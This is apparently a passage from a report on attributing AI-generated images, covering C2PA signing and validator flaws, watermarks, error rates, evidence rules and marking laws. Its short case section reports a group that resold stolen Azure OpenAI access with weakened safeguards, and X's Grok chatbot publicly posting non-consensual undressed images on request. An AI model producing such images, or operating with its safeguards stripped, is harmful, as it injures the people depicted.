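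## Signed provenance records and the C2PA standard

A provider can also attach a signed statement of origin to each file. This requires no knowledge of the generator's internals, because the signing software runs after the generator finishes and treats its output like any other file. The leading format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. C2PA calls these signed statements manifests, and their public name is Content Credentials.

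### One file from signing to validation

Suppose North signs every picture generator A makes. When A finishes the picture of the burning warehouse, North's software writes several assertions, which are separate statements about the file. One might record that a generative model created the picture, and another might hold a thumbnail.

One assertion ties the record to this particular file. It relies on a cryptographic hash function H, which turns any amount of data into a short string of bits. Changing even one bit of the data gives a different string, and finding two inputs with the same string is practically impossible. This assertion, called the hard binding, contains

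b = H(bytes of the file outside the excluded ranges)

The software has to exclude at least the part of the file that will hold the manifest, because the manifest doesn't exist yet. It may exclude other parts too.

The software then lists the hashes of all the assertions a₁, …, a_n in a claim and signs the claim with North's private key:

claim = [H(a₁), …, H(a_n)]

σ = Sign(private key, claim)

Only someone with North's private key can produce the signature σ, and anyone can check it with the public key. A certificate authority issues North a certificate that links the public key to North. A timestamp authority can add a signed statement of when σ existed. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, explains that validators can then check indefinitely whether the signer's certificate was valid at the time of signing. The assertions, claim and signature form the manifest, which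 the software usually embeds in the picture file.

Suppose a picture agency crops the picture in an editing program that supports C2PA. The program writes a new manifest for the cropped file and includes North's manifest as the record of an "ingredient". The new file usually doesn't contain the original picture, so nobody can later use it to check North's hash b. According to C2PA's explainer, the program therefore validates North's manifest when adding it and records the result. Anyone who receives the cropped file relies on the agency's software for that check.

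When the newspaper receives a file, its validator checks σ with the public key and looks for the certificate's issuer on a trust list. It then recalculates the hash of every assertion and the hash b of the file. If someone has changed a pixel, the file's hash no longer matches b. If they have also replaced b, the hash of the assertion containing it no longer matches the claim. If they have updated the claim as well, the signature check fails.

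Ordinary recompression also changes the bytes and breaks the hard binding, even if the picture looks the same. A manifest can therefore include a soft binding, either a watermark in the pixels or a perceptual hash. A perceptual hash is a short code based on how the picture looks, so it changes little when someone resizes or compresses the file. If a picture has lost its manifest, a soft binding can help locate a stored copy of the manifest online. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification forbids using a soft binding as the hard binding, because a soft binding can't establish that a file is unchanged.

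### What a valid signature proves

If all the checks succeed, the newspaper knows that someone able to use North's private key signed these assertions, and that neither the assertions nor the protected bytes have changed since. It doesn't know whether the assertions are true, and C2PA doesn't present the system as a test of whether a picture shows a real event.

North also takes responsibility for only some of the contents. The specification attributes to the signer the assertions that the signer's own software created, but not those the software gathered from elsewhere, such as text a customer typed. It doesn't attribute ordinary metadata to the signer either, so a GPS position stored in the file is North's statement only if North repeats it in an assertion of its own.

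A valid manifest signed by North is North's testimony that generator A made the picture, whereas a classifier infers from the pixels that A probably did. North is in a position to know, so its testimony is better evidence than a classifier's answer, as long as North is honest and has kept its key safe. The investigator also has to check who signed the manifest, because anyone with their own certificate could sign one that names generator A.

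The manifest normally won't identify the customer, because the core standard leaves out people's identities to protect privacy. Extensions allow people to add this information.

How much to trust the assertions also depends on where they are signed. Young and colleagues at Microsoft point out that a company can protect its signing software and key in a data centre, but the owner of a personal computer can alter any program on it, including the one that writes the assertions. They considered phones easier to secure. However, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) presents an AI-generated image that validated as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel camera app. That app holds the highest security rating C2PA currently defines.

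Even an untampered camera signs every photo it takes, including a photo of a screen that shows a generated picture. Sony's Camera Authenticity Solution adds a separate check that the subject was three-dimensional, which the signature alone can't establish.

### Revoked certificates, replaced timestamps and conflicting validators

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) examines how well C2PA achieves its security goals. The full study covers version 2.2 of the specification, several validators, and version 0.1 of the conformance program through which C2PA certifies products. The researchers found problems in how the specification puts the parts together and in the checks it lets validators skip, but no fault with the underlying cryptography. Their April 2026 summary extends the criticism to versions 2.3 and 2.4.

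C2PA claims that validators can detect tampering with the manifest and changes to the file outside the excluded ranges. Golaszewski and colleagues add three goals that they consider essential. Validators should agree with the signer about the time of signing, agree with one another, and detect changes anywhere in the file. The study concludes that C2PA achieves none of the five goals. Failing the three added goals is less serious because C2PA never claimed to meet them, but the problem with revoked certificates affects all five.

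If a thief copies North's private key, North can have its certificate revoked. This helps only if validators check for revocation, which C2PA makes optional for privacy reasons. Validators that do check must ask an online service about the particular certificate, which can reveal what someone is looking at. C2PA forbids them from downloading a list of revoked certificates instead, although Golaszewski and colleagues argue that a list would protect privacy better.

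A photographer demonstrated a weakness in the Nikon Z6 III by getting it to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature as valid, while Verifieddit, another certified validator, reported it as invalid. Neither reported the revocation. A newspaper using only one of these tools could not have known that the other gave a different result, or why.

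Checking online whether a certificate is still good remains optional in newer software. An open-source validator from Google, written for version 2.4 of the standard, accepts proof included in the file. If the file contains no suitable proof, the validator skips the online check and records this as information, not as a failure.

Someone can replace the timestamp without breaking the signature, because the timestamp covers the signature but nothing that North signed refers to the timestamp. Validators then display the new date without a warning. An honest timestamp authority certifies only the current time, so a replacement should make a record look newer, not older. Someone could still mislead the newspaper by presenting a signed picture of last year's fire as a picture of today's. Golaszewski and colleagues suggest including a signed timestamp among the assertions, where the signature would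 protect it.

Excluded ranges create a different risk. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves the GPS position outside the protected bytes so that people can remove it later. The researchers changed the position in one of the phone's photos, and a certified validator displayed the false location without detecting the change. Under the specification, the signer hadn't vouched for that location, but a reader who sees it beside a valid signature is unlikely to know this.

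Old records can also stop validating. A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. In a presentation for IPTC, Quinn (2025) said that content signed under C2PA's older interim trust list should always remain valid if its certificate was valid at the time of signing. The Arizona picture shows that archives can't rely on validators to give that result.

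Certification doesn't guarantee that a validator works as intended. Golaszewski and colleagues report that the conformance program relies largely on what companies say about their own products, without examining the code or testing the products. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* credits the same program with making implementations behave "consistently and predictably", a claim that is hard to reconcile with the contradictory results for the Nikon image.

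C2PA fixed some of the problems in version 2.3, released in January 2026. That version and the Pixel 10 Pro both adopted some of the researchers' suggestions. When C2PA announced the version, it said it had updated how validators check data and detect tampering. Version 2.4 followed in April and, according to Golaszewski and colleagues, addressed none of their remaining concerns. C2PA doesn't appear to have published a direct reply to the study. Golaszewski and colleagues consider the idea behind C2PA promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism or legal evidence.

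### Why a missing record proves so little

Someone who only wants to hide a picture's origin doesn't need any of these attacks, because they can remove the manifest. According to C2PA's security guidance, the system does not protect against complete removal. Manifests are also often lost by accident. Young and colleagues note that some social media sites remove metadata from uploaded pictures.

Suppose North attaches a signed manifest to every picture it generates, and 2% of all other pictures also start out with one. If the newspaper received every file directly from its source, a picture without a manifest could not be an unaltered file from North. But if 90% of pictures lose their manifests before reaching the newspaper, 90% of North's pictures will arrive without one, compared with 99.8% of the others. A missing manifest then reduces the odds that North made the picture by only about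 10%. The reduction is even smaller if the sender meant to deceive the newspaper, because such a sender would have removed any manifest.

C2PA's explainer gives the answer "Maybe" to whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, but adds that nobody should judge a file by the missing credentials alone. Young and colleagues expect people to become more suspicious of unsigned media as signed media become common. This suspicion could harm people who document abuses with phones that don't sign pictures.

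A missing record would be stronger evidence of a fake if an organisation signed everything it published and people checked the files on its own website. Government Communications' *Content Credentials*, from October 2026, describes a British government trial on some of its own content. As long as only some of that content has a record, a missing record can't show that a picture is fake.

Young and colleagues found that platforms take "vastly different approaches" to displaying these records, which makes it hard for users to know what a label means or where to find the details. They recommend that platforms keep the information about edits and let users download the full manifest. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to detect provenance data in common formats, keep it where technically feasible, and show users what it contains.

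If a platform resizes or recompresses a picture, the hard binding in the original manifest will fail, even if the platform keeps that manifest. The platform would need to sign a new manifest that describes its changes and includes the original as an ingredient. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms explore this.

### What watermarks and stored fingerprints add

Young and colleagues studied whether other signals could make up for missing manifests. They work for Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, and their proposal centres on the signed record. They assume that a provider generates and signs the picture in a secure data centre, adds a watermark that points to the manifest, and stores a copy of the manifest and a perceptual hash of the picture (a fingerprint in the registry sense).

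They then considered how attacks and errors could affect each signal, and listed 60 possible combinations of results. Twenty of these give high confidence that the file is exactly the one the provider signed. In all 20, either the file still has a valid manifest, or its watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file.

Both routes therefore end with the same exact check. Because the watermark is in the pixels, it can lead the investigator back to a manifest that someone has removed, but it can't replace the manifest. If someone copied the watermark from another picture, the check will expose the forgery because the hash in the stored manifest won't match the file.

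This second route is of limited help for pictures from social media, because a platform that removes the manifest often recompresses the picture too. The watermark may survive and lead to North's stored manifest, but the hash won't match, and Young and colleagues classify this result as low confidence. The mismatch doesn't show whether the picture was only recompressed or someone also altered an important detail.

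Stored fingerprints can help when both the manifest and the watermark are gone. The provider searches its database for a similar perceptual hash, and a person then has to compare the pictures to rule out a chance match. Storing thumbnails for that comparison adds to the cost. Young and colleagues conclude that stored fingerprints can't provide high confidence but recommend them for manual investigations of serious cases.

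They suggest showing the public only high-confidence results and giving forensic investigators access to the rest. This would help the newspaper's investigator, because a partial match could lead to North's original picture, and comparing the two would show what had changed.

A detailed manifest can also keep a correct watermark detection from misleading people. Suppose someone uses an AI tool to change an unimportant detail in a real photograph of a warehouse fire, and a detector finds the tool's watermark. The manifest can include a thumbnail of the original photograph and mark the region the tool changed, so readers can see that the edit was trivial.

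The combination offers less protection in the opposite case, where someone removes both signals from a generated picture and signs it as a camera photograph with a stolen certificate. Young and colleagues expect a good validator to reject the picture if the owner has reported the theft. But the validator has to learn of the theft and act on it, which some validators did not do in the Nikon case.

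### A valid record that contradicts the watermark

Young and colleagues propose a checking sequence in which a validator doesn't need to look for a watermark if it finds a valid manifest and a matching hash. This makes sense for a picture that a trusted company generated and signed itself. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) shows what skipping the watermark check can miss when the signer is someone else.

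They generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL and added a 256-bit watermark from Meta to identify them as AI-generated. They then made two signed versions of each picture. In the first, the manifest recorded that a generative model had created the picture and named the model. In the second, it recorded only that someone had edited the picture in a photo editor. C2PA permits this omission because it doesn't require signers to disclose that a picture is AI-generated.

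The pixels in the two versions were identical, and the watermark remained readable in both, with 99.9% of its bits correct on average. The signatures were also valid, since each manifest was unchanged after signing. The researchers uploaded one picture to the public Content Credentials Verify website in three forms:

| Version of the same picture | What the website reported |
|---|---|
| Watermark, no manifest | No Content Credential |
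| Watermark, manifest that disclosed AI | AI-generated, with the name of the model |
| Watermark, manifest that omitted AI | Edited, with no mention of AI |

The website doesn't check for watermarks, so its result depended entirely on the manifest. It displayed a warning that the certificate's issuer was unrecognised, because the researchers had signed the files with their own certificate. They expect a trusted certificate to remove the warning but did not test this.

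The second manifest contains no explicit claim that a person made the picture, although Nemecek and colleagues describe it as asserting human authorship. The deception comes mainly from omission, since a reader who sees a valid record of an edit may assume that the original was a photograph.

Their remedy is to check both signals and compare the results:

| Valid manifest? | AI watermark? | Classification by Nemecek and colleagues |
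|---|---|---|
| No | No | Silent zone |
| No | Yes | Fragile provenance |
| Yes | No | Authenticated content |
| Yes, and it discloses AI | Yes | Verified synthetic |
| Yes, but it doesn't disclose AI | Yes | Authenticated fake |

This method classified all 3,500 test files correctly, including pictures that the researchers had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. At least 90% of the watermark's bits survived in every picture, above the 75% that the detector required.

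The perfect score shows that comparing the signals is easy when both are readable. It doesn't show how well the method would work against someone who removes the watermark first, because the experiment included no files with a valid manifest and no watermark. The method would classify such a file as "authenticated content". It would give the same label to a picture whose manifest openly disclosed the use of AI but whose generator had added no watermark, so the checks don't establish everything the label implies.

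The label "authenticated fake" can also be wrong. A real photograph with a genuine camera manifest would get this label if someone forged an AI watermark onto it. So would a photograph that someone retouched with an AI tool that adds a watermark, then exported from an ordinary editor that didn't record the AI edit. Comparing the manifest with the watermark shows that they conflict, but not which one is misleading.

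If the newspaper found such a conflict in the warehouse picture, it could ask the signer for the original file and ask the watermark's provider whether the mark appears genuine. An earlier manifest among the ingredients might also explain where the watermark came from.

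## From an attributed image to a responsible person

Even if the newspaper's investigator can show that generator A made the picture of the burning warehouse, the newspaper can't name the person responsible. North's logs may record which account sent the request, but the account could be registered under a false name, shared by several people, or used by someone who stole the password.

### Four links between a picture and a person

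The investigator needs separate evidence to link the image to a model, the model to a provider, the provider to an account, and the account to a person.

| Link | What can supply it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Image to model | Fingerprint, inversion, watermark, signed manifest | Closely related models, removal, forgery |
| Model to provider | Manifest, provider's watermark, or proof that only one company runs the model | Public or leaked weights, resellers |
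| Provider to account | Provider's logs, or a watermark that differs for each account | Deleted logs, false matches |
| Account to person | Payment details, phone number, network address, seized devices, testimony | Shared accounts, stolen credentials, false names |

The pixels provide no evidence for the last link. Errors also accumulate across the four links. If each link is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

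A manifest signed by North covers the first two links, and its timestamp helps with the third. If North generates two million pictures a day, a timestamp accurate to the second leaves about 23 requests to check. A fingerprint covers only the first link, so North would have to search its records for the picture itself, which it can do only if it has kept its outputs or their perceptual hashes. The police can usually get a court order requiring North to search, but a newspaper can only ask.

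When A's weights are public, attributing a picture to A does not identify the person who made it, and there may be no provider or log. An investigator then has to start from whoever posted the picture. A seized computer can help, because some popular programs for running open models save the prompt and settings inside each picture file. An examiner with the same weights and settings may be able to regenerate the picture and compare the two.

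### How often a match is right

Even the first step, attributing an image to a model, is less reliable than the test's accuracy suggests if few of the images examined come from that model. Suppose that 1,000 of a million images come from model M, and that a test for M flags 99% of M's images (its sensitivity) and 1% of the others (its false positive rate). It flags 990 of M's images and 9,990 of the others, so only 990 of the 10,980 flags, or about 9%, are correct.

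The same calculation works with odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (sensitivity / false positive rate)

Before the test, the odds that a random image came from M are 1 to 999. A positive result multiplies them by 0.99/0.01, or 99, which gives 99 to 999, or about 1 to 10. This multiplier, called the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence, while the starting odds depend on what else the investigator knows.

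| Situation | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test on the whole million | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| One test on 10,000 images that include all 1,000 of M's | 990 | 90 | 92% |
| Two tests with independent errors, whole million | 980 | 100 | 91% |
| Two tests, where half of the first test's false flags also fool the second | 980 | 4,995 | 16% |

Narrowing the pool helps as much as a second test, but the investigator needs a reason to do so that is independent of the test. For example, the warehouse picture might have first appeared on a group of accounts that had already posted pictures with North's manifest.

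A second test helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Two classifiers trained on the same images probably respond to similar textures, and both could wrongly attribute images from a fine-tuned relative of M to M itself. A fingerprint and a signed manifest fail for different reasons, so agreement between them is stronger evidence. They still aren't fully independent if someone is trying to frame North, because that person has a motive to forge both.

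The 1% rate is an average over the images the tester used. A pool full of fine-tuned relatives of M would produce far more false flags than the table shows. Livne and colleagues' network usually failed to recognise models of this kind as unknown.

### Two cases in which the source was clear

In early 2025 Microsoft described a group it calls Storm-2139, which had been misusing its Azure OpenAI service. Microsoft had noticed that some customers' credentials were being used to generate content that its rules forbid. Its investigators concluded that the customers were victims of the group, which had stolen their credentials and was reselling access with the safeguards weakened. The content included sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

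The account records therefore led first to the wrong people. Microsoft made more progress after a court order let it seize a website the group relied on. It said that some suspected members then emailed its lawyers to blame others, and it publicly named four alleged developers. Microsoft did not mention fingerprints or watermarks when it explained how it identified them. It had seen the misuse on its own service, so it didn't need to work out where the pictures came from.

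The second case needed even less forensic work. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok's account posted the results as public replies. Anyone reading the exchange could see the generator, its provider and the account that had made the request. If the account was anonymous, only the identity of the person using it was missing.

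Neither case began with a picture of unknown origin, so they don't test whether a fingerprint or watermark can lead investigators to a person. They do show that investigators can use a provider's records, seized property and statements from the people involved to establish links that they couldn't establish from the pixels.

### What courts ask of forensic evidence

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. Whoever offers the testimony has to show that it more likely than not rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court gave judges several points to consider:

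- whether the method can be tested and whether anyone has tested it
- whether other experts have reviewed it
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people use it
- whether the relevant field generally accepts it

These are factors to weigh, and a method doesn't have to satisfy all of them. Some American states rely mainly on general acceptance. English criminal courts also consider whether an expert has properly accounted for a method's margin of uncertainty.

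Fingerprint methods do well on the testing and publication criteria but badly on the error-rate criterion. Researchers have measured many error rates, but only on particular collections of images, and Mou and colleagues found that accuracy drops sharply on unfamiliar kinds of subject matter. A court would want the error rate for images with content and compression similar to those of the disputed image.

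An expert could measure that rate. Suppose the expert collects 3,000 comparable pictures that A didn't make, processes them in the same way and finds no false match. If the false positive rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^3,000. Setting that to 5% gives p ≈ 0.1%, so the expert could be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1% for pictures of this kind. The figure would not cover deliberate forgery, because nobody knows how often people forge a generator's fingerprint.

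Fingerprint matching is also weak on standards and general acceptance. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, covers "forensic detection", meaning ways to recognise a system's output after someone has stripped its marks. It calls these methods "not deemed mature enough" to meet the law's quality requirements. Providers may offer them as an extra and restrict the results to verified experts. A defence lawyer could cite that assessment against a fingerprint match, although it concerns labelling content, not evidence in court.

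Error rates are easier to measure for watermark detectors, although the tiny error rates for identifying a customer rest partly on assumptions. The other side may have trouble checking any of these figures, because the provider usually keeps the key and the detector's workings secret.

The code may improve this somewhat. Companies that sign it agree to measure their detectors' error rates on varied content and to test whether their marks resist copying, removal and regeneration. But no recognised benchmarks exist yet, so companies may use their own, and they have to show the documentation only to the authorities. The human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) asked for public summaries of test results in its comments on an earlier draft. Signatories also agree to provide, on request, a signed copy of any detection result with a hash of the file and the time. This would prove what the detector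 reported about a particular file, but not that the report was correct.

Signed manifests and server logs fit existing rules of evidence better. Under American federal rules, a qualified person can certify that a record came from a reliable electronic process, or that a copy matches the original because their hashes are identical. The parties can still dispute whether someone stole the signing key, whether the manifest's assertions were true, and who was using the account.

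A civil claimant usually has to show that something is more likely than not, while a criminal prosecutor has to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. A lone match from the million-image example would fail both tests, since it is right only 9% of the time. A match that is right 92% of the time could satisfy a civil court that M made the picture, but the claimant would still have to prove who used M. An expert would be seriously wrong to tell the court that a 1% false positive rate means a 99% chance that M made the picture, because that chance also depends on the starting odds.

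### What the law now requires of providers

Laws in the European Union, California and China now require providers to mark generated images. All three were in force by December 2026.

| Law | In force since | What the hidden mark has to convey | Tracing to a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for older systems) | That AI generated or manipulated the content | Not required |
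| California AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Provider, system and version, time, unique identifier | Not required, and the public detection tool may not reveal personal data |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | That the content is synthetic, the provider's name or code, a content number | Not in the mark, but providers have to keep some user records |

Article 50(2) requires image, audio, video and text outputs to be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that the later date applies to systems already on the market before 2 August. A July amendment to the act introduced that date. The Polish technology magazine iMagazine, in *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026), reported on 2 December that the duties had taken effect that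 day.

The code of practice is voluntary and offers companies one way to show that they comply. For images, it asks for both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. It doesn't name a metadata standard, but according to IPTC, only C2PA meets the criteria. By the end of July, about 190 organisations had signed the code, according to the European Commission (2026). They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX models.

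The code requires the metadata to record only whether AI generated or manipulated the content. It encourages companies to add the name of the system, the provider and the time, and lets them add the model's version. The law therefore doesn't directly require the information an investigator most wants. The detection rules partly make up for this, because each signatory has to offer a free tool for checking whether its own system made a file, and a positive result identifies the provider. Police, the media and fact-checkers get free access without limits on volume. By 2 February 2027, signatories also need a way for their detectors to work together, such as a marker that shows which detector to use.

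California requires the mark to carry more information. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) applies to publicly accessible systems with more than a million monthly users, and its marking duties cover images, video and audio but not text. The hidden mark must convey the four items in the table, directly or through a link, as far as is technically feasible and reasonable. A provider that breaks the law faces a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

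A 2025 amendment also covers open models. From January 2027, websites that offer model weights or code for download may not knowingly provide a system that doesn't place the required marks. This could make unmarked models harder to find in California, but it won't affect copies that people already have.

Legislators have considered changing the act again. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) analyses a bill that would extend the act to providers of every size and remove their duty to offer users a visible label. It quotes the bill's author, who concedes that some marking methods can't yet withstand deliberate attacks. In August, Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) still described the million-user threshold and the visible label as part of the law.

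The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued China's labeling measures in March 2025. The measures require visible labels for many kinds of content and a hidden label in the file's metadata. They encourage watermarks but don't require them. Platforms have to check the metadata of files that users upload. If a platform finds no hidden label but detects other traces of generation, it has to label the file as suspected synthetic content. Forensic traces therefore have a legal role under the measures, but only as grounds for suspicion.

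### Whether providers should be able to trace users

None of the three laws requires a mark that identifies the user. China's record-keeping rules come closest to user tracing. A provider may supply content without a visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must then keep a record of who received the content for at least six months. Separate rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, require providers to verify users' real identities before letting them publish. Together, these rules often let the authorities trace content from a provider to a person without examining the pixels.

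California's law, by contrast, bars a provider's public detection tool from showing "personal provenance data", which includes any unique information that someone could reasonably associate with a particular user. The tool must show "system provenance data", such as the name of the generator. SB 1000 would go further and bar providers from demanding more personal information than compliance strictly requires before letting someone use a generator. That rule would be hard to combine with identity checks like China's.

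The unique identifier in California's mark could still help trace a user. If North gives each picture a random number and stores that number with the account that requested the picture, North can look up the customer, while everyone else sees only the number. The statute doesn't require North to keep such a list. It also doesn't make clear whether keeping one would make the identifier personal provenance data, which the public tool may not display.

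Under Europe's code, logging is optional and covers only outputs. The code states that the measure creates no general commitment to keep prompts or monitor users. Signatories that log outputs for detection must give users control over what is stored and for how long, and must delete the logs once they have served their purpose. The log entry for the warehouse picture may therefore be deleted before anyone asks about it.

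User tracing can expose people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an activist who uses AI to blur the faces of protesters. WITNESS argued that metadata should contain no personal information by default and that any exceptions should be strictly necessary or chosen by the user. It didn't think Europe's data protection law was enough, partly because people disagree about what counts as personal data in signed metadata. It also expected countries without such a law to copy the code. The final text partly follows this advice by encouraging signatories to add richer metadata "without including privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information", and to keep any necessary personal data in a separate field.

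A mark can threaten privacy even if it contains no name. If North put the same string in every picture from one account, anyone who could read the string could group that customer's pictures, and a single picture posted under a real name would link all the others to that name. Using a different random number for each picture avoids this.

Supporters of tracing can reply that victims also have privacy. Someone whose face appears in a fake sexual image has a strong claim to learn who made it, and a provider can answer a court order without revealing the user's identity to the public. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, bans systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent if the provider has not taken adequate precautions. Its recitals suggest that providers who keep control of a system, for example through a web interface,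 could track and report misuse, as long as they comply with privacy law.

This reply better justifies keeping logs for a limited time and disclosing them by court order than putting a user's identity in every file. Even then, someone can steal the logs, and courts in some countries would order disclosure to punish dissent. The benefit is also limited, because a careful offender can use an open-weight model on a home computer. WITNESS raised a related problem with marking, warning that people who spread disinformation with open weights would face "zero friction" under the draft code. User tracing would have the same gap, so it would mostly catch people who use hosted services carelessly, while every other customer of those services would lose some privacy.
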